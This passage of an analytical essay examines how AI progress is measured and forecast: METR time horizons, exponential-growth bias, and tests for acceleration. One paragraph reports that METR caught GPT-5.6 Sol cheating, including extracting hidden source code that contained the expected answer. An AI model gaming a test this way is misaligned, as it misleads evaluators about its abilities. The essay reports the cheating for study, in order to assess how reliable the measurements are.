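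The second is an item-response model. It gives each task a hidden difficulty, which depends on human time through a shared spline but can differ from the spline's prediction. Part of the difference is common to a family of similar tasks, and part is specific to the task. The model also allows for repeated attempts by one system at one task tending to end the same way. In METR's data, 83% of these sets of attempts were all passes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, which is the assumption behind the simpler curve, the figure would be about 60%.

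Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by repeatedly holding back about a fifth of the task families, fitting the models to the rest and scoring their predictions for the held-back results. Both new models scored better than the simple curve on all twelve combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the margins of error are too wide to show a difference.

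The spline rises in a nearly straight line for very short tasks and for long ones, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes. So a system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

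Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which they call "entirely empirical". One of their results supports the shape of METR's line. Their item-response model gives each system an ability score that involves no measure of time. When rescaled to fit METR's chart, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from their own model do. They attribute this to METR's curve using a system's results on every task, so that the flat stretch does little to distort the system's overall ranking. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length.

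The best systems crossed the flat stretch of the spline between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of 40 minutes. A sudden jump in the corrected horizons over those months would therefore be weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability. For the strongest recent systems, all three models give nearly the same curves, so the correction hardly changes the latest readings. But nobody knows the shape of the spline beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks at the time. Horizons could leap from days to months with little improvement in ability if the spline is flat there, or stall while ability keeps growing if it is steep.

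### What METR's hours leave out

Writing for METR in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, listed the method's limits. He thought many readers overstated the precision of the measurements. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

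His list also covers what the hours refer to. The same method gives similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. The tasks are tidy and self-contained, a program can check whether they were done correctly, and AI companies train their systems on problems of that kind. Horizons are much shorter on the companies' own research work, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The hours are also based on how long a capable newcomer takes. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real fixes to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI performance matched the contractors' times. A 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean a manager can hand over every task shorter than X, because some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or more.

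In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, because the tasks are unrealistic and he considers the sample of people small and biased. That goes too far if the question is whether growth has sped up. If every human time were three times too long, the error would rescale every horizon equally and leave the growth rate unchanged. Kwa similarly defends the long-run trend, though he never claimed much for any single horizon.

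The defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task, and METR's data are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 were rated at 8 hours or more, but only 5 of those lengths came from timing people, and the other 26 were estimates. If the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high, recent horizons are too long and recent growth looks faster than it was. METR's later analysis found that a fifth of such estimates miss the true length by more than a factor of four, and that the longest entries in noisy data tend to be overestimates. A rough correction cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

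The length of the longest tasks in a collection also limits the time horizons it can measure. To locate a system's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the system fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that the interval around its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

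The next month's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three estimates of its horizon, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

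METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to its measure, in an update published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best systems, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They did much worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A horizon of a working week therefore describes work that someone can check, and it would be a mistake to extend it to work in general.

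### Longer tasks or longer runs

The blogger who criticised Mollick's curves also objected to the time horizon itself. Once an AI system is good enough for extra running time to improve its answers, a growing horizon might only mean that people are letting systems run for longer. The exponential growth would then be in the resources the systems use.

This objection rests partly on a common misreading. A two-hour horizon means that the tasks would take a person two hours, not that the AI system ran for two hours. AI systems typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Extra time also doesn't help a system that keeps repeating a failed step. When Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts, they found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating actions that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, and o1 in only 2 of 32. The objection applies only to systems that can use more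 time productively, and reaching that point took an improvement in ability.

Still, METR doesn't hold spending constant across systems. It limits running time and the amount of text a system can process, and checks that the allowance was large enough. That is a sensible way to find out what a system can do, but some of the growth in horizons could come from larger allowances. The blogger points to a puzzle benchmark on which the leading system cost $8.08 per attempt and the runner-up $5.07, while a markedly weaker one cost $1.27. The better systems cost more to run, but they also differed in other ways, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from spending.

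A better test gives old and new systems the same budget. METR has done this to measure the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human experts achieve equal improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial. Six AI systems tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already competed for two years, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, which would cost roughly $2,500 to $3,750 in human labour. The trial covered only one task, the effects were small, and the estimate of human cost is very uncertain. But the older systems had the same budget available, so longer runs can't fully explain the improvement. To find out how much they explain, METR would have to plot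 time horizons at a fixed cost per task.

### A checklist for choosing a measure

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions to ask of any scale that expresses AI ability in outside units such as hours. This section uses several of them and adds others that matter for determining when a knee occurs.

- Does the measure still have room at the top? The best systems should fail a fair share of the tasks, and the weakest should pass some.
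- What is the unit, and are equal steps in it equal gains? On a time horizon, check the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes and anything beyond the longest task that people have actually completed against the clock.
- Did the same tasks, marking rules and spending limits apply throughout? If they changed, use only systems that someone has re-tested under the new conditions.
- Is the margin of error smaller than the change in question? A single horizon that could be 5 hours or 66 can't date a break.
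- Do the tasks resemble the work that the claim is about? Results on checkable software tasks support claims about checkable software tasks.
- Does a second measure, built from different data, bend at the same date? The ECI and the time horizon make a useful pair, though both rely on tests that people design with current AI systems in mind.

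## Mistaking the start of the curve for a straight line

The most common mistake in forecasting a measure is to extend its latest stretch at the same slope. People make this mistake easily because every smooth curve looks straight up close. Over a short time h, a smooth quantity changes by its slope times h, plus a correction for the bend that is roughly proportional to h². Halving h therefore cuts the correction to about a quarter.

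An exponential curve bends little, even over a full doubling. If a quantity grows exponentially from 1 to 2, the straight line joining those two points is never more than 0.09 above the curve. At its widest, the gap is 6% of the quantity's value.

Suppose a quantity grows from 1 to 2 in four months. Twelve months later, it would reach 5 if it grew linearly and 16 if it kept doubling every four months. Linear growth would not reach 16 until month 60, 44 months later than exponential growth.

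Forecasts still come out too low if the forecaster redraws the line after each new reading. At month 8 the forecaster expects 3 and sees 4. A new line through the last two readings gives 6 for month 12, when the quantity is 8. The next line gives 12 for month 16, when the quantity is 16. Each forecast is a quarter too low, and the forecaster can mistake each miss for a one-off surprise.

### Two stretches that look alike

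People mistake both the start of an exponential curve and the middle of an S-curve for a straight line. Between 27% and 73% of its ceiling, a logistic S-curve differs from the tangent at its midpoint by less than 2% of the ceiling. If the quantity doubled every four months early on, it takes almost a year to cross that stretch.

The table compares an exponential curve, a straight line and an S-curve with a ceiling of 3. All three go from 1 to 2 in four months.

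| Month | Exponential | Growth over the month | Straight line | Growth over the month | S-curve | Growth over the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 1.19 | 19% | 1.25 | 25% | 1.24 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 19% | 1.50 | 20% | 1.50 | 21% |
| 3 | 1.68 | 19% | 1.75 | 17% | 1.76 | 17% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 19% | 2.00 | 14% | 2.00 | 14% |
| 16 | 16.0 | | 5.0 | | 3.0 | |

The test is to calculate percentage growth over equal periods, which is constant only on the exponential curve. On a logistic curve whose growth rate starts at r, the rate falls to 0.73r when the quantity reaches 27% of the ceiling and to 0.27r at 73%. Percentage growth also falls along the straight line, so a fall rules out exponential growth but doesn't prove that there is a ceiling.

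Two readings give only one growth rate, with no other to compare it to. More readings help only if they are accurate. If each reading could be off by 5% in either direction, true monthly growth of 19% could be measured as anywhere from 8% to 31%, a range that covers every growth rate in the table. METR's margins of error on a single time horizon are far wider than 5%.

A longer record distinguishes the three growth patterns better than a closer look at a short one. By month 8 the exponential quantity is at 4, the line at 3 and the S-curve at 2.7, far enough apart to tell which is which despite errors of 5%. The forecaster needn't always wait for new readings, because older ones can also distinguish them. Four months before the table begins, the exponential quantity stood at 0.5, the S-curve at 0.33 and the line at zero.

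### What psychologists have found

People underestimate exponential growth even when they can see the numbers. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria gave participants an imaginary pollution index for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict its value in 1979. The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants predicted less than half of that.

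*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the simple model that fitted such answers. When the true series multiplies by e^b in each period, people continue it as if it multiplied by α·e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would continue the pollution index at 22% a year instead of 172% and reach about 400 in 1979. Repeating the last year's gain of 93 each year would give 613, so the bias can put estimates below even a straight line through the last two points.

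Timmers and Wagenaar found that showing people more of an exponential series didn't improve their forecasts. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, they reported much smaller errors when people saw a shrinking quantity, such as the land available per person as a population increases, instead of a growing one. Even so, only about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers gave answers that met the statistical norm.

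A fair objection to the pollution question is that five numbers can't show how the next five years will go, and a participant could sensibly expect a government to step in before the index reached 22,000. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) avoids this problem by starting with a question about the past. It reports three online experiments run with American participants in March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases in the United States on each of the previous five days. The rise had already been in the news, but their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

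In the second experiment, half the participants first read a short warning that people tend to imagine steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were more accurate, but still too low. In the third, everyone read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first had to estimate four intermediate values, three days apart. This group's final forecasts were 173% higher than those of the people who forecast the final number directly, and its members were more willing to support social distancing. Working in steps helps people see what a doubling time implies, but not whether the doubling will continue.

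The bias also shows up in household finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total for a $1,000 purchase paid off in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 may well put the rate at 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, mainly because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after adjusting for many other differences between households. This is a correlation in old data, and the instalment question measures more than an understanding of compounding. But the same bias would lead people to undervalue long-term saving: $1,000 growing at 7% a year becomes about $7,600 in 30 years, while adding $70 a year to the same $1,000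 gives $3,100.

Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of the participants asked to estimate case numbers believed that others would underestimate them, and then showed the same bias themselves. Expressing growth as a doubling time instead of a daily percentage reduced the bias. Using a spreadsheet would also help, but Levy and Tasoff (2017) found in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* that people overestimate their ability to solve such problems, with or without one.

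Logarithmic charts are better for forecasting exponential growth, but they make it harder for people to describe what a graph shows. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots of linear and exponential data. Participants extended the linear data well but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, apparently because they sometimes mistook it for a quadratic curve. Using a logarithmic axis or removing the noise reduced the error. Jones (1984) had similarly argued in *Perception of inflation* that people perceive exponential growth as polynomial rather than as a weaker exponential. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people made more mistakes on a logarithmic scale when describing a graph, but more on an ordinary scale when predicting where it was going.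 A short lesson reduced both kinds of error.

### AI forecasts that were too low

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero at Google DeepMind, applied this argument to AI in a widely read essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared talk of an AI plateau to the first weeks of the pandemic, when commentators still treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility although the trend in cases already pointed to one. He argued that people saw AI systems making mistakes and concluded that the systems would never do the work, without asking how quickly the mistakes were disappearing. The podcast episode *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* summarises his forecast as agents that can work a full day on their own by 2026, and expert-level breadth by 2027.

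Schrittwieser's employer profits if people believe him, but the first part of his forecast has held up on METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February. Horizons are shorter when the work has to succeed four times out of five, and the best 80% horizon METR had published by early May was 3 hours 6 minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has the longest record of forecasts that can be compared with results. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament, some of them subject experts and some "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. Language models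 scored much higher than both groups had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In late 2025 it asked the panel to predict the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early.

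This miss looks worse than it is because, as a reader pointed out under the article, the test had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, not always the same one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. Still, the expert forecasts look like straight-line thinking. They start from 7%, or one problem in 15, and rise by 7 points in the first year and about 5 points a year after that.

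The panel's forecasts of time horizons went wrong in a different way. When the survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts had expected by December had already happened.

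Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, roughly the long-run rate METR had published in 2025. So the median expert could have reached this forecast by assuming exponential growth with an outdated doubling time, in which case telling them that AI grows exponentially wouldn't have helped.

Forecasts of revenue show this more clearly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the answers of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to advance quickly. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. But many of those who explained their reasoning also expected exponential growth and underestimated its rate, assuming that revenue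 would double or triple in a year when it grew 4.8-fold.

### AI forecasts that were too high

The same 421 people overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real faults in software. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score was 81%. Some of them had reasoned that the score already stood at 72% and that scores approach the maximum quickly once they reach the "steep part of the s-curve". These forecasters were right to expect an S-curve but misjudged their place on it. A logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, and 72% is well past halfway even if the ceiling is 100%.

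*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the same mistake on a larger scale. In the scenario, AI takes over software development in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. It predicted that the best score on the SWE-bench Verified test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13.

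Unusually, the group had filled its scenario with numbers it could later check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that, overall, the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion by October instead of June. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was well behind schedule.

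The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. By August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. The rise doesn't necessarily mean AI had sped up, because the group had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including its badly wrong ones for mid-2025 benchmark scores.

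Progress at 65% of the predicted pace is a fairly small miss in calendar time. The scenario's year of upheaval would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later once the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff. But the error in the predicted level compounds. If a forecaster expects a doubling every 4 months and growth runs at 65% of that pace, the actual doubling time is 6.2 months. The forecast is then about twice the actual level after one year and more than four times the actual level after two.

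Forecasts of the 80% time horizon show how far apart the two kinds of error can be. On a path that matches *AI 2027*, the horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The panel's median expert forecast for the same date was 3.4 hours. In February the AI Futures Project judged the horizon to be advancing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace. That was weak support for the scenario, because the path steepens and most of its rise was still to come. To get from 3 hours 6 minutes in early May to 120 hours by New Year, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours, three and a half times the experts' forecast and a tenth of the scenario's.

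### What each error costs

For planners, the harm from this mistake depends on how long they need to prepare. Suppose a regulator needs a year to prepare for the day when the quantity that went from 1 to 2 in four months reaches 16.

A regulator who forecasts with straight lines sees no urgency at month 4, because the line reaches 16 at month 60. At month 8, a new line reaches 16 at month 32, so the regulator can still wait a year before starting the 12 months of preparation. At month 12, the line reaches 16 at month 20, and the regulator starts at once, already late. If growth stays exponential, the quantity reaches 16 at month 16, eight months before the preparations are finished.

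A regulator who trusts the four-month doubling time starts preparing at month 4 and is ready at month 16. If growth from month 4 runs at 65% of the expected pace, the quantity reaches the level they prepared for at month 22 or 23, and the preparations go unused for about six and a half months. If the quantity follows the S-curve in the table, it never gets past 3 and the preparations are wasted.

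The two delays are of similar length, so what matters is how much harm each month of delay does. Running out of hospital beds in an epidemic is far worse than having empty ones, and a government that lacks safety tests for a dangerous system is in much the same position. A company that borrows to build data centres too early has the opposite problem, because it pays interest on chips that lose value before customers need them. Households may face both risks at once. A student who ignores AI may train for work that is disappearing, while one who drops out because an AI scenario predicted when that work would end may find that the predicted date changes.

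Forecast dates move in both directions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. Then, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo works on these forecasts full time, and his estimate shifted by about a year and a half in three months.

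Because these forecasts are so unstable, it makes sense to do the cheap, reversible preparation on the fast schedule and delay expensive commitments until another reading or two has narrowed the range. The regulator can draft rules and recruit testers at month 4, then use the reading at month 8 to decide how much to build. The exponential forecast for that month is 4, compared with 3.1 for growth at 65% of the pace and 2.7 for the S-curve. This works only if the forecasts are written down. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends recording a prediction and later comparing it with what happened, since people who failed to imagine exponential growth also tend to forget that they failed.

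## Testing whether progress has sped up

The experts who forecast time horizons in the spring of 2026 seem to have used a doubling time that was already out of date. A doubling time goes out of date when the growth rate changes, and two of the claims about the knee concern such a change. One is that the growth rate rose at a break and then held steady. The other is that growth has become faster than exponential, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The same four steps test both:

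1. Take the logarithm of each reading. Exponential growth then forms a straight line, a break forms a corner, and faster-than-exponential growth keeps bending upward. ECI scores can go in as they are, because equal steps on that index already correspond to roughly equal multiples of the time horizon.
2. Calculate the doubling time over successive windows. If a quantity grows from H₁ to H₂ in d days, its doubling time is d × ln 2 / ln(H₂/H₁).
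3. Fit three shapes to the early part of the record: a straight line, a line with a break, and a curve that keeps steepening.
4. Compare how well each shape predicts later readings that played no part in the fitting.

The last step is necessary because a line with a break always fits old data at least as well as a straight line, which it can match by having no corner. It usually fits better even when growth was perfectly steady, because it can bend toward random errors. Those errors don't repeat in new readings, so a false corner makes the predictions worse.

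### Doubling times between pairs of systems

METR re-measured leading AI systems on a larger set of tasks in January 2026. These are four of the 50% horizons from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with the doubling time between each system and the one above it.

| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 174 days |
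| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 89 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 188 days |

Without GPT-5, the table shows a clear speed-up. The horizon doubled every 174 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every 113 days from then until Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5 included, the doubling time halves and then more than doubles, ending up longer than it began, so a reader could have inferred a take-off in August and a slowdown in November.

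The margins of error are wide enough to produce swings of this size. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, on its older tasks, the 95% interval ran from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. Even if the 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is exact, a horizon of 109 minutes would mean a doubling time of 317 days since then, and a horizon of 20 hours would mean 63 days. Kwa said he couldn't decide between values from 3.5 to 6.5 hours, and even that narrower range gives doubling times from 151 down to 101 days. If the horizon had kept doubling every 174 days, as it did before, Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached 178 minutes, which is also inside METR's interval. These two readings therefore can't show that growth sped up.

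An error in the last measurement affects the estimated doubling time less over a longer window. If that measurement is wrong by a factor of two, the count of doublings is off by one, however long the window is. There were only 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, so an error of that size could put the doubling time anywhere from 80 to 193 days. There were 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which narrows the range to 131–179 days.

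Very short windows are almost useless for measuring the doubling time. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. That implies a doubling time of two months, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon was at the low end, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been no better than GPT-5.2.

### Why METR's doubling time depends on the start date

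METR fits a line through all the systems that set a record when they came out, rather than drawing lines between pairs of systems. This averages away some of the noise, but the slope still depends heavily on where the line starts.

| Start of the line | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the horizon had grown at one steady rate since 2019, the start date would hardly matter, so these figures are evidence of a speed-up. But they aren't independent, because all three lines include the systems released since 2024.

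Starting the trend line in 2024 also makes the speed-up look larger. On METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and the best systems of March 2024 still had about 4 minutes. The horizon then doubled 6.3 times to reach 320 minutes. That is one doubling every 156 days measured from March 2023, but one every 100 days measured from March 2024, because the later start leaves out the quiet year before the recovery.

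Windows that don't overlap avoid this problem, and showed a milder change. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had seen good arguments for much faster progress that year, which might have led to an 8-hour horizon by August, but he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

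The measured speed-up also depends on the set of tasks. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211. The long-run figure of 196 days lay inside that interval, so the apparent speed-up could have been noise. On the enlarged set, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, to 131 days, while the figure since 2019 barely changed. Part of the speed-up in the January table therefore came from remeasuring recent systems with more long tasks.

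In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12. If the correction cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time between them would lengthen from 113 days to 130. That is still shorter than the earlier 174 days, but the January figure of an 89-day doubling time since 2024 is probably somewhat too short.

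### A hyperbola fitted on the wrong scale

Soon after GPT-5 came out, an amateur analyst fitted a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity on a date in the near future, to METR's horizons. It seemed to match the data far better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 compared with 1.29.

A reader who checked the code found that the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then measured both errors on the ordinary scale. The longest horizons dominate the error on that scale. Missing a horizon of 320 minutes by 10% counts about 80 times as much as missing GPT-4's 3.5 minutes entirely. Fitting to logarithms gives every system equal weight, so the exponential was bound to look worse.

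When the reader fitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. He then fitted the hyperbola to the logarithms, and its error was much larger than the exponential's. The original analyst accepted the correction.

The exponential's better fit is weak evidence about the years ahead. The reader also tried a double exponential, which grows much faster in the long run, and an S-curve, which levels off. Both fit the data about as well. This kind of comparison can expose a bad fit, but it doesn't test predictions, because each curve was judged on the same data it was fitted to.

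### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most thorough test so far that uses unseen readings. It covers four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of problems with the same kind of statistical model as the ECI;
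- a similar index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's early model o1, work through a problem in writing before they answer. A third was a line with at most one break, which the software added only if the better fit justified the extra complexity. The other five steepen continuously. From slowest-growing to fastest, they are a line with a small logarithmic term, a quadratic curve, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Because the time horizon was already in logarithms, an exponential curve here means double exponential growth in hours.

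Epoch tested how well each curve, fitted to earlier systems, predicted later ones. For the time horizon, it first fitted every curve to the data up to January 2024 and scored the predictions for everything later. It then added the next system, refitted the curves and scored the new predictions, repeating this until the end of the record. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. They also checked whether removing a single system, or a tenth of the record, would change which curve predicted best.

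A cluster of new releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting systems, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, one by holding the latest record until the next and the other by drawing a line between records. The main conclusions held for all four.

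Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, rather than following a single line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best across the three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

Reasoning is a plausible cause of that break, but it wasn't the only thing that changed in 2024. Over the same few months, companies began to use more computing power when a model answers and to rely more on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch can date the change but can't separate these causes.

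The record is also not enough to tell whether growth follows two straight lines or a steepening curve. On each of the three measures, several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, because the record contains only one big change and a smooth curve can pass close to a single corner. The predictions separate only after that change, when the two lines predict a constant rate and a steepening curve predicts a rate that keeps rising.

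A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't targeted such conditions. If so, the speed-up is narrower than the other three measures imply. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. They also rate many of the same systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

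*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps. That is a serious problem for any claim of steady steepening, because a different scale could straighten the curve, but a smaller one for a claim of a sharp break. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a corner by the same factor, so the corner stays on the same date and the ratio of those slopes doesn't change. Only a scale with its own kink could create a false break. METR's hours may have such a kink in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. It could exaggerate the growth of 2024, when the best horizons rose from about 4 minutes to 40. It is less likely to explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon of 60 minutes was already above that stretch.

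### Readings since the break

The ECI has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, as the two lines predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the company's own version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is 17% faster, but the two versions may not be comparable and the periods overlap, so it is at most a hint that the rate is still rising.

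When METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, many people on social media took it as a new take-off. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disagreed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that Mythos was not far off trend on the ECI, and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. The first point is good evidence against a new break in the trend. The second matters to anyone relying on the system, but has little bearing on the growth rate. If success falls off with task length in the same way for old and new systems, requiring a higher success rate shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

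METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives a newer doubling time. Faisal reports that the length of task the leading systems can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January figures, had found the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but it doesn't show a further speed-up either, since METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time since 2024 were roughly four months in the original chart and, before the correction, 89 days.

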